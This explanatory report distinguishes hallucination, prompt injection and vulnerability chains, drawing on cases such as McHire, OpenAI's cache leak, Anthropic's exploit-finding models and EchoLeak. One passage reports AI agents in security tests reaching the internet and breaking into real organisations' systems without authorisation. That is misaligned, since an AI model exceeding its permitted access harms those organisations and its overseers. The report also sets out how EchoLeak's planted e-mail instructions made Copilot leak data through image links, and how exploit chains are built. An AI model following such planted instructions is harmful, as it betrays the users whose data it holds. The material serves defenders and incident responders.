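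The best rates have fallen quickly. Jackson and colleagues highlighted Claude 4.5 Haiku's low rate of 26% in 2025, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%, in a table that Artificial Analysis published earlier in 2026. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but that change alone would hardly explain a fall to 4%. But a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. In another edition of the table, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate at 1%. A model can achieve that by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

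Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, instead measures how faithfully models summarise documents. According to its introduction to the current leaderboard, it gives each model unpublished articles to summarise. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper on the company's methods, describes how a detection model looks for claims that the text doesn't support or that contradict it. Lenz, a site that checks claims, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Amazon's Nova Micro each had a hallucination rate of 5.5% on the leaderboard in March 2026. This figure is second-hand and covers only three models, two of them small, so it doesn't show what the best models can do.

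Google's FACTS suite tests both abilities and reports accuracy rather than errors. Its four parts cover images, memory, web search and supplied text, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score at launch, 68.8, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the scoring for supplied text, in which judge models check whether a response meets the request and then whether the document fully supports it.

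| Test | What the model works from | What counts against it | What the figure is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Its training alone | A wrong answer where it could have declined | Questions it did not get fully right |
| Vectara's leaderboard | An article to summarise | A claim that the article contradicts or doesn't support | Summaries |
| FACTS, supplied text | A document and a request | Failing to meet the request, or an unsupported claim | Responses, reported as accuracy |

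Argon's 4% and GPT-5.4 mini's 5.5% do not mean that the two models are about equally reliable, because the figures come from tests that count different errors. A summary fails Vectara's test if it adds a true detail that the source document doesn't support, whereas AA-Omniscience has no source document to compare answers with.

Even within one test, a hallucination rate can mislead because of its denominator. Suppose one assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 5. AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, so the assistant's rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Another assistant gets 20 right and 8 wrong and declines 72, for a rate of 8 out of 80, or 10%. The second assistant has a much lower rate, even though it gave more wrong answers and far fewer correct ones. A travel company choosing between them would need to know how many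 questions each answered correctly, got wrong and declined, preferably using its own customers' questions.

### What retrieval, abstention and checking leave

Retrieval helps most with facts that are missing from the training text, such as a customer's booking. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. They also point out that a model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful, and that search doesn't help it count letters. Vectara's results show that a model can add to or contradict a text it has been given. The retrieved text may also be wrong, as with the bees, or may contain an attacker's instructions.

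Retrieval works well only if the model already has some knowledge. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that misreads an acronym. It will search for the wrong thing and retrieve a real document that doesn't answer the question.

Abstention can eliminate false answers completely, but it leaves questions unanswered. Shao calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable", but Kalai and colleagues regard errors as inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining. A program that used a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Both positions are reasonable, depending on how much a product is expected to answer. The list-and-calculator program could handle a few hundred questions about baggage, but it could not run a customer mailbox. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that,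 for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

Checking works best against a definite record. Ordinary code could have compared every name and booking number in the travel assistant's reply with the customer's file before the reply went out. That check would have stopped the reply whether the man was real or invented. Free text is harder to check, and Shao notes that fact-checkers struggle with subtle errors such as invented citations.

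When no record exists, a product can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This would have caught the three birthdays. It won't catch a falsehood that the model learned from its training text and repeats every time, so agreement can make a wrong answer seem more credible.

### Hallucination or confabulation

The usual objection to the word "hallucination" is that it describes a disorder of perception, and a model that invents a hotel guest hasn't perceived anything. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience, but keep the word because the field uses it. Shao adds that the system neither understands accuracy nor intends to deceive, so "lying" would be wrong as well.

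NIST's term "confabulation" also comes from medicine, where it means that people with memory disorders fill gaps with false memories they believe. It is a closer match because the model also fills a gap with plausible text, but it still compares software to a patient.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" more narrowly than NIST does, for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that change arbitrarily when someone repeats the question. By that definition, the three birthdays are confabulations, but a false date that the model gave every time would not be. NIST's definition covers both. Researchers do not agree on "hallucination" either. Horokh and Rizzo's lecture notes define it as any false information that a model outputs, which would include an accurate summary of last year's baggage rules.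 Everyday usage is even looser, so an engineer who reads "the assistant hallucinated" in an incident report should ask what it wrote and what was in its context.

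## What is a vulnerability chain, and how does AI come into it?

If the man in the travel company's reply is a real customer, the fault may be in the software around the model. An attacker often needs several flaws in that software to succeed.

### Why one flaw often achieves little

Programmers know that their software contains mistakes nobody has found yet, so they protect it in layers. A web browser, for example, runs code from strangers whenever somebody opens a page, so the part that handles the page works inside a sandbox, which keeps it away from the user's files and other programs. An attacker who finds a flaw in that part and takes control of it can still do very little.

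Operating systems have layers too, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's report on one of its models. In Linux, a single vulnerability often allows just one forbidden action, such as reading the memory of the kernel (the core of the system) or writing to it. Linux also puts the kernel's code and data in a random place in memory, so an attacker who can only write doesn't know what he is overwriting. If he can also read the memory, he can find the record of his own privileges and give himself more.

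Sometimes an attacker needs only one flaw. The same report describes a mistake in FreeBSD, another operating system, that for 17 years could have given anyone on the internet complete control of certain servers. The usual protections against such mistakes happened not to apply to that code. Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable if they had relied on reading the code alone.

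### How the steps connect

In one small example of a chain, Anthropic's model found two bugs in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Both were in the code that keeps track of network data. The first was a missing check that let a nonsensical value through, normally with no effect. The second could crash the machine, but only if a number was both below one limit and above a higher one, which looks impossible. The nonsensical value caused an arithmetic error that let the number pass both tests, so an outsider could use the two bugs together to crash the machine over the network.

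An engineer who found either bug alone could reasonably have given it the lowest priority. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, writes in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that low-severity bugs like these traditionally sit unseen in a backlog.

### McHire

Most McDonald's franchisees recruit staff through McHire, a platform whose chatbot, Olivia, collects applicants' details and gives them a personality test. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe how they got into McHire in the summer of 2025.

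They became interested because people on Reddit complained that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. They applied for a job and tried prompt injection, which failed, apparently because the bot could only give prepared replies. Then they noticed a login page for staff of Paradox.ai, which made McHire, and logged in with "123456" as both the username and the password. SecurityWeek reports that Paradox.ai had left the default login on a test account. The account only controlled a test restaurant whose employees all worked for Paradox.ai, so the researchers had not yet seen any real applicant's data.

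From inside, they could see that the site fetched each applicant's record by number. The server didn't check whether the person asking had a right to that record. When they changed the number, they received a stranger's name, e-mail address and phone number, along with a token for logging in as that person. Security staff call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

The default password got the researchers into the test restaurant, and the missing check gave them access to everyone else's records. Anyone who already had a McHire account with an inbox could have exploited the missing check without the default password. The password mattered because it let anyone on the internet do the same.

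Carroll and Curry say that more than 64 million applicants were exposed, but their title refers to applications. One person can apply several times, so the number of people may be lower. Exposure also doesn't mean that the data was stolen, and McDonald's said that the researchers had viewed only five records, according to Communications of the ACM. The password stopped working within two hours of their report on 30 June, and Paradox.ai confirmed the following night that it had resolved both problems.

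The AI Incident Database has an entry for the case, which includes CSO's *McDonald’s AI hiring tool’s password ‘123456’ exposed data of 64M applicants* (2025), even though the model hadn't failed. Olivia's strange answers drew the researchers' attention but played no part in the exposure.

### How severity scores treat a chain

Security staff often use scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which run from 0 to 10, to decide which flaws to fix first. The base score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do. It covers one vulnerability at a time, so it can badly understate the danger of a flaw that attackers mainly use to reach another.

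The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which maintains the system, gives guidance on chaining in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) and the earlier *User Guide* (2019) for version 3.1. An analyst may score the chain as a whole by combining the easiest attack conditions among the flaws with the worst damage among them. The scores below illustrate the effect using McHire. They are based on the version 3.1 formula and are not official ratings.

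| Flaw | Who can use it | What it exposes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default password | Anyone on the internet | A little | 5.3, medium |
| Missing check | Anyone with an account | Every applicant's details | 6.5, medium |
| Both together | Anyone on the internet | Every applicant's details | 7.5, high |

If the flaws also allow an attacker to alter data, two medium scores can combine into a critical one (9.0 or more). But an analyst has to notice the chain before scoring it. A company that fixes flaws in order of their individual scores could address a single flaw rated 7.0 before either of the two in the McHire chain.

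### Three ways a chain enters an AI incident

At McHire, the flaws were in **the software around the model**. Every AI product has such software, including login pages, databases and the servers that run the model. An attacker who breaks into it can take or alter data without sending the model any input.

**Attackers can also use AI to find and link flaws** in other people's software. The victim may not have any AI products, and its staff would deal with an ordinary break-in that happened unusually fast. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a year of attacks involving AI that Anthropic's security staff studied. Anthropic said that hackers it linked to China had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations in a 2025 espionage campaign. ITnews' *ШІ практично самостійно провів найбільшу кібератаку у світі* reports that the AI carried out 80–90% of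 the operations and people stepped in at only a few points. Automation on that scale doesn't require a chain, because a model can also save attackers time by trying simple attacks against many targets.

Finally, **an agent may exploit flaws on its own**, against a target that nobody chose. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the same month. Responders who look for a human intruder in such a case may never find one. They need to know the agent's task, what it could reach and which flaws it used.

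### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

A model that only finds bugs is of limited use to an attacker, who still has to turn them into a working exploit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, the new model produced 181 working exploits.

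Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a short prompt to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test for possible vulnerabilities, and wrote a report if it found one. The researchers ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to assess which reports were real and important.

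In one Linux experiment, researchers gave the model a list of 100 known flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to use each one to gain higher privileges, adding other flaws where needed. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The model also found new flaws and linked two to four at a time into nearly a dozen chains that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that this ability to assemble complete attacks worried Anthropic most.

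All of those Linux attacks required the attacker to already have access to the machine. The model also found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over the network, but as of April, the kernel's layered defences had stopped it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans.

These are Anthropic's claims about its own product. It withheld the details because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when it announced them, but it published a cryptographic fingerprint of some of the withheld reports so that others can check later that it hasn't changed them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some claims are difficult to verify in the meantime. They also had contractors review 198 of the model's vulnerability reports, and the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

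*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* said that Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". Fortune (2026) reported research by the security firm AISLE suggesting that free models could have detected several of the same flaws. However, AISLE gave those models the sections of code that contained the bugs, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. Spotting bugs is also only part of the work, and earlier models could already do it fairly well.

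### Cloudflare's test

Cloudflare tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. The company took part at Anthropic's invitation and sells security products, but it knew the code and had to deal with whatever the model found.

It had put other leading models through the same process, and they found a fair number of the same bugs. They typically explained why a bug mattered but didn't establish whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview combined several minor bugs into one serious attack. It wrote and ran code to test the attack, and tried something else if the attack failed.

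False alarms were a problem throughout. Cloudflare writes that models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that reports full of words like "possibly" far outnumber the solid ones. It deliberately sets its own system to over-report, because it would rather dismiss a false alarm than miss a real flaw. It doesn't single out Mythos Preview for blame, and found that model's reports clearer and less hedged than those of other models.

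To reduce noise, Cloudflare has a second agent try to disprove each finding. For flaws in shared code, another agent then traces whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw. These checks are sensible, but chains make them harder to get right. The crash in OpenBSD looked unreachable until the model found the other bug, so a company that discards every flaw that looks unreachable may discard half of a chain.

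By late May, Anthropic and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They now struggled to verify, disclose and patch all these flaws, rather than to find them.

### The October report

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, published on 27 October 2026, describes five attacks that an unreleased research model developed.

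The Chrome attack shows the layers most clearly because it needed four flaws. The model used one to corrupt memory in the part of the browser that runs a page's code, and another to get out of a small inner sandbox. A third revealed how a more privileged part of the browser had arranged its memory, and the fourth let the attacker run code there, outside the main sandbox. In the demonstration, a Mac running standard Chrome opened a web page. Seconds later, with no further click, the Calculator app started, standing in for the harmful program an attacker would have run.

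Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) compares Anthropic's account with public records.

| Software | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A user who opens a web page | Code running outside the sandbox | Google credits Anthropic's researchers and Claude for some of the fixes |
| Safari | A user who opens a web page | Browsing history, cookies and data from other sites | Apple credits them for the main fix |
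| Android | A stolen, locked phone and a USB cable | Photos and other data | The Hacker News could not find the fix |
| Windows | A network connection to a suitable server | A crash, as often as the attacker likes | The CVE entry names a different component |
| Linux | A server running one particular network service | Complete control without a login | The kernel has a fix, but not every Linux distribution had adopted it |

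Anthropic describes all five as attack chains, but the Windows attack appears to use a single flaw, and it neither steals data nor runs code. The discrepancy in its CVE entry may be harmless, since Anthropic and Microsoft could be describing the same fault in different ways. The missing Android fix is harder to judge, because Anthropic says Google has made it.

The credits are good evidence that the Chrome and Safari flaws were real, but they don't show how much of the linking the model did by itself. TuttoTech's *Anthropic* (2026) says the model built the Chrome chain after some initial guidance, and that the human contribution is unclear because Anthropic hasn't described every stage. The results are also Anthropic's own. Two days after publication, the Czech site Root.cz noted that the model was not publicly available and that Anthropic's report contained no evidence of an independent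 repetition. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment without the model, though they could test the finished exploits if they had them.

The closest outside result is weaker and involves an older, public model. In VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*, a researcher at the security firm Hacktron reports that he built a working chain with a Claude Opus model in a week, with about 20 hours of hands-on work and about $2,283 in usage fees. He targeted the desktop app of the chat service Discord, which contained an outdated copy of Chrome's software. This supports the claim that models can help an expert build chains, but not that they can do it alone against fully updated software.

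The Linux result is probably the most significant if it holds up. In April, Anthropic reported that the kernel's defences had stopped Mythos Preview from breaking in remotely. Six months later, it reported a successful remote attack. The attack depended on a particular configuration, so it would not have worked on every Linux server.

### Why breaking one link may not last

A chain needs all its links, which gives defenders an advantage. Suppose an attack requires four flaws and the developer patches each one in time with probability one half, independently of the others. The attack remains possible only if all four patches are late:

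(1/2)^4 = 1/16 ≈ 6%

Now suppose that attackers know three interchangeable flaws for every link. To close a link, the developer has to patch all three in time, which happens with probability (1/2)^3 = 1/8. Each link therefore stays open with probability 7/8, and all four do with probability

(7/8)^4 ≈ 59%

The developer patches flaws as quickly as before, but the attack now survives more than half the time. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of flaws and to a developer who has a 90% chance of patching each flaw in time.

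| Interchangeable flaws per link | Chain survives if each patch has a 50% chance | Chain survives if each patch has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 32% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 2.8% |

It is realistic to assume several flaws per link. Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, reports that by Anthropic's count, 21 of 62 Chrome flaws with CVE numbers could compromise the part of the browser that draws pages, and 13 could get an attacker out of the sandbox. Not every flaw in one group will work with every flaw in the other, but attackers would have had plenty of combinations to try. If models keep finding flaws faster than developers can fix them, more software could move down the table. Developers can counter this by using the same models to find and patch the spare flaws first.

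The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that the flaws are independent. Google fixed all 62 by Chrome 156, so users who installed that version received all the patches together, and those who didn't missed all the latest ones. The danger is therefore concentrated in copies that haven't been updated. Discord's app, for example, contained Chrome 138, but the flaw that the Hacktron researcher used was fixed in Chrome 147. A company that updates its staff's browsers can easily miss a copy inside another program.

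Patching faster helps, as the right-hand column shows, but it has limits. Cloudflare knows of security teams that aim to go from a published CVE to a working patch within two hours. A team whose usual tests take a day can only do that by skipping them. Cloudflare also let a model write patches for a while, and a few fixed the original bug but broke something else.

It therefore recommends designing software so that a flaw in one part doesn't open the others, and putting defences in front of an application to keep attackers from reaching its flaws. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious, because models get through tedious work quickly. Hard barriers should hold up better.

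The travel company's booking system could check on every request that the user is allowed to see that booking. An intruder who stole a customer's login would then see only that customer's trips, whichever flaw he used to steal it.

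## Why do non-specialists confuse them?

Customers, journalists and managers mix up these failures for four main reasons: the symptoms look alike, the terms are misleading, organisations classify the same cases differently, and each diagnosis puts the blame on someone different. The evidence is strongest for the first reason, and some of the rest is inference.

### Users see only the output

On 20 March 2023, several ChatGPT users found other people's conversations listed in their accounts, as Security Affairs reported. OpenAI traced the leak to a bug in ordinary software, but anyone who saw a strange title could reasonably have thought that the chatbot had made it up or that a hacker had got into their account.

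OpenAI's servers kept user data in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that they didn't have to check the main database for every request. They reached the cache through a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection received it, even if it came from a different user. Usually this caused an error. But if the leftover data matched the type the software expected, the software treated it as valid and sent it to the wrong person.

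The same bug may have exposed the names, e-mail addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during one nine-hour window, though OpenAI believes very few people's details reached anyone else. OpenAI described no attacker, and the language model played no part in the leak. A similar bug at the travel company could have put a real man's booking into a stranger's reply.

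A software fault can also change what the model writes, which makes the fault even harder to tell from the model's own errors. In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third affected a shortcut the software used to find the most probable next tokens quickly, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

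A reader can't tell whether a wrong word is one the model rated as highly probable or one the software picked by mistake. Users' reports didn't help much, because they contradicted each other. The routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and 16% in the worst hour. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the exchange usually went there too, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The token-picking bug could also spoil the answer to a prompt on one attempt but not on the next, much as an LLM's answers normally vary.

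Anthropic's engineers had far more information than users did, but they still took weeks to work out what was wrong. The first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls limited which conversations the engineers could read.

Many users don't notice errors. In YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, one in nine daily users said they had never encountered a hallucination, though some of them have probably read one and believed it. People also often have to guess how an agent works. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of first-time users, found that they inferred this from the agent's results rather than from clear cues in the product.

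### Misleading terms

A manager who remembers SQL injection may expect prompt injection to have the same kind of patch because both are called "injection". David C warns against this mistake.

People also use "jailbreak" for prompt injection. Collard (2026), an executive at the security firm KnowBe4, writes in *Beware the poisoned prompt* that direct prompt injection is "often referred to as 'jailbreaking'". One of her examples is a car dealership's chatbot that a user talked into selling a luxury car for $1. That is prompt injection, but hardly a jailbreak in the stricter sense, because a sales bot is supposed to discuss prices.

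Of the three terms, "hallucination" has broadened the most. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students to describe hallucinations they had seen. Nearly a quarter of the comments about specific problems concerned wrong or invented sources, which fit the usual definition, but 14% were about answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. Other students complained that the model had ignored an attached file or gone along with a wrong solution they proposed.

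Like the students, some researchers use "hallucination" loosely. According to *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, the most widely used definition in language-processing research covers any output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. This definition leaves out the cause. The stray Thai characters in Claude's answers are arguably nonsensical, so they would count as hallucinations even though a misconfigured server produced them. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects definitions from papers in health and other fields, and they range from any response that isn't factual to "unexpected or meaningless outputs" that appear coherent.

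Researchers don't always make the distinctions they think they should. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they did so in their own work.

### What people understand

CMOtech US reports a poll of 1,021 American adults by Bospar, a public relations firm. Only 23% correctly identified a confident wrong answer as a hallucination, fewer than the 30% who blamed a coding error or a filtering rule. Another 26% blamed bad data sources. The result probably depends a lot on which options Bospar offered, but the engineering students made some of the same mistakes when they answered in their own words. Some thought a model looks up its answers in a database and makes something up when it finds nothing. One suggested that the code "may have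 some errors".

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used LLMs, 82% said they knew about hallucinations. This seems to show much better understanding than Bospar's survey did, but Bospar's respondents had to recognise an example of a concept, which is harder than saying one knows it. Ryser and colleagues also recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, so their sample probably knew more about AI than the public does. Even in this sample, 14% were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

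None of these surveys has separate results for managers, and there seems to be no survey of what non-specialists take "prompt injection" to mean. The word "injection" plausibly makes them expect a patch, but that is an inference from the word's history. There is better evidence that people confuse hallucinations with software faults, though it comes from one commercial poll and one class of students.

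### How organisations sort the cases

Even someone who knows the terms will find that organisations group the failures differently. *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides by Kumakaw on NIST's website, presents the approach of Google's Trust and Safety team. The team classes hallucinations as "AI incidents", which concern a model's output and logic. It puts prompt injection under "AI-connected cyber incidents", in which AI multiplies a traditional threat. Ordinary cybersecurity incidents, such as unauthorised access, form a separate category, where most vulnerability chains would belong.

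The travel company's strange reply could fall into any of the three categories under this scheme, depending on its cause. NIST's planned categories, "AI under attack" and "misuse or malfunction", divide the cases in yet another way. Another of Kumakaw's slides lists prompt injections and agents that act wrongly because of a mistaken inference as two risks of the "agentic era". That grouping makes sense for planning, because both can lead to an unwanted action, but it won't help an employee tell them apart.

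Companies with bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws, also set their own rules on which issues qualify. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and counted how often they put each kind of issue in or out of scope. More than a third of the vendors had no public channel for reports, and only 48 mentioned AI issues.

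| Issue | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Hallucination had the lowest acceptance rate, at 14%, but that is one mention out of seven, so a single policy change could double it. (The paper's introduction gives 17%, which doesn't match these counts.) The figures also cover only written policies, and vendors may handle the reports they receive differently. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has patched a prompt-injection flaw even though its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

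The choice of word could still affect how a vendor handles a report. If the travel company's customer said the vendor's model had hallucinated, the vendor might well reject her report as out of scope, but it would probably investigate if she said she had received another customer's data.

Few customers will read a bug bounty policy, so any confusion this causes is probably indirect. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents they examined, but only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. Much of what the public hears about as AI failure therefore falls outside what security teams treat as a security matter, which may help explain how the confusion arises.

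### Who gets the blame

Each diagnosis of the travel company's reply would suit somebody. If the model made the man up, the company can blame the model's developer, who can answer that all models make such errors and that the company should have checked the reply. If a stranger planted instructions in an e-mail, the company and the developer can both claim to be victims, although the company chose to give refund powers to an agent that reads strangers' e-mail. If the booking software let one customer see another's record, the blame falls on whoever wrote or configured that software.

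OpenAI's explanation of the ChatGPT leak caused an argument of this kind. It began by attributing the leak to "a bug in an open-source library", and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said much the same. Slashdot presented this as shifting the blame in its headline, *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Leaked Some Payment Data, Blames Open-Source Bug*. On Hacker News, a discussion forum, one commenter called the explanation unfair because OpenAI had failed to catch the bug in its own testing, while another saw nothing wrong with talking about bugs in open-source software.

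OpenAI's technical account supports both sides. The bug was in the library, but OpenAI had changed its own server in a way that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests, which triggered the bug. It later added checks that cached data belonged to the user requesting it. A company can influence who gets blamed by choosing which true cause to mention first.

Anthropic faced a different suspicion, that it had secretly made its models worse to cut costs. It said that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that the problems came from "infrastructure bugs alone". Anthropic had an interest in that explanation, because a bug is less embarrassing than secretly cutting costs. But it also gave dates, affected models and fixes for each bug, which makes the explanation more credible than a bare denial, though outsiders can't check most of the figures.

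Vendors' reasons for rejecting reports are similarly convenient, though often sound. Seven vendors in Piao and colleagues' study said that the reported attack was expected model behaviour, and eight said that it had too little demonstrable impact. OpenAI states in its policy that model safety issues can't be "fixed directly". A bounty programme is designed to pay for flaws that engineers can repair, and they can't patch one false answer the way they would patch a missing check. But the same reasoning lets a vendor avoid paying for problems in its product. The study doesn't establish whether this influenced any vendor's policy.

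### When a broad label is enough

The public may not need these distinctions. YouGov found in April 2026 that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, could say what "LLM" stands for. The journalist Taylor Lorenz responded that people don't need to know what the term stands for to use one. Some security researchers take a similar view of attacks. Piao and colleagues describe a command that leaks sensitive data as a vulnerability whether it works through SQL injection or an LLM, so the result matters more than the mechanism.

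Using one broad label for all three failures is right when people should do the same thing whatever the cause. A passenger who doubts a departure time should check it with the airline, whether the assistant invented the time or an attacker planted it. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber in March 2023 needed to know which of her card details a stranger might have seen, not how a cache works. A broad label is also the honest choice while nobody knows the cause. Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) named the problem by its symptom.

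The staff who decide what to switch off need more than that, because a wrong diagnosis can leave the real fault active. A label that sounds broad but implies a cause can also mislead customers. If the travel company tells the woman that its assistant "hallucinated", she will reasonably conclude that the man doesn't exist and delete the e-mail. If he does exist, she will have deleted evidence of a leak, and he may never hear that a stranger received his travel dates. The company could instead say "Our assistant sent you a wrong reply and we are finding out why", which is just as easy to understand and is true whether or not the man exists.

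## What if an incident involves more than one of them, or none?

The travel company's investigators may find that two explanations are true at once. A stranger's e-mail could have contained an instruction for the assistant to look up another customer's booking, and the booking software could have allowed the lookup because it was missing a check. Or the investigators may find that none of the three explanations fits.

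### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw Microsoft patched in its 365 Copilot assistant, combined prompt injection with weaknesses in the software around the model. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending an employee one e-mail. The employee didn't have to click anything, only use Copilot as usual. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account.

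The e-mail contained instructions for the model, worded as if they were for the employee, and Microsoft's injection detector let it through. The researchers repeated the instructions under headings about common office topics, such as leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve the e-mail for many different questions. When an employee asked about one of these topics, Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents, and the model followed the instructions.

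At this point the attacker had gained nothing, because Copilot's answers go to the employee. The attacker had therefore instructed the model to put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, and whoever runs the server at that address can read the request. Microsoft had two safeguards. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The page loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites on request.

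The EchoLeak attack needed both the injection and the gaps, so it was a vulnerability chain that began with prompt injection. An outsider had no way to put a link into Copilot's answers except through the injection. If the gaps had not existed, Copilot would have shown the employee an odd answer containing data he was already allowed to see.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first known case of prompt injection causing real data theft in a production system, but Willison (2025) wrote that a dozen products had already had the same kind of vulnerability. The main novelty was that the victim didn't have to click anything. The word "theft" needs qualifying, because the researchers took the data in their own tests and, according to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

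The travel company's assistant has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The public record of EchoLeak describes only part of this. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of that record, describes the flaw in one sentence as "Ai command injection" and files it under a single weakness. It mentions neither the link filter nor the approved sites. A security team that read only this record could conclude that the model was the whole problem.

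The record also contains two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores reflect the same ratings for how easy the attack is and how much confidential data it exposes. But Microsoft judged that the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, while the database's analysts judged that neither was true. Changing only the first of those judgments in the database's score would raise it from 7.5 to 8.6. So even specialists with the same facts disagreed about whether the attack had crossed a boundary.

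*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. Both attacks started with hidden instructions in an e-mail. In ShadowLeak, the agent itself visited the attacker's address from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might have no trace of the leak. Both flaws are prompt injection, but an investigator would have to look for the evidence in different places.

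### Invented names that attackers can register

Hallucination can also help an attacker. Programmers build much of their software from packages, which they install by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can register an unused name. If a coding assistant keeps recommending a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malware under that name and wait for people to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

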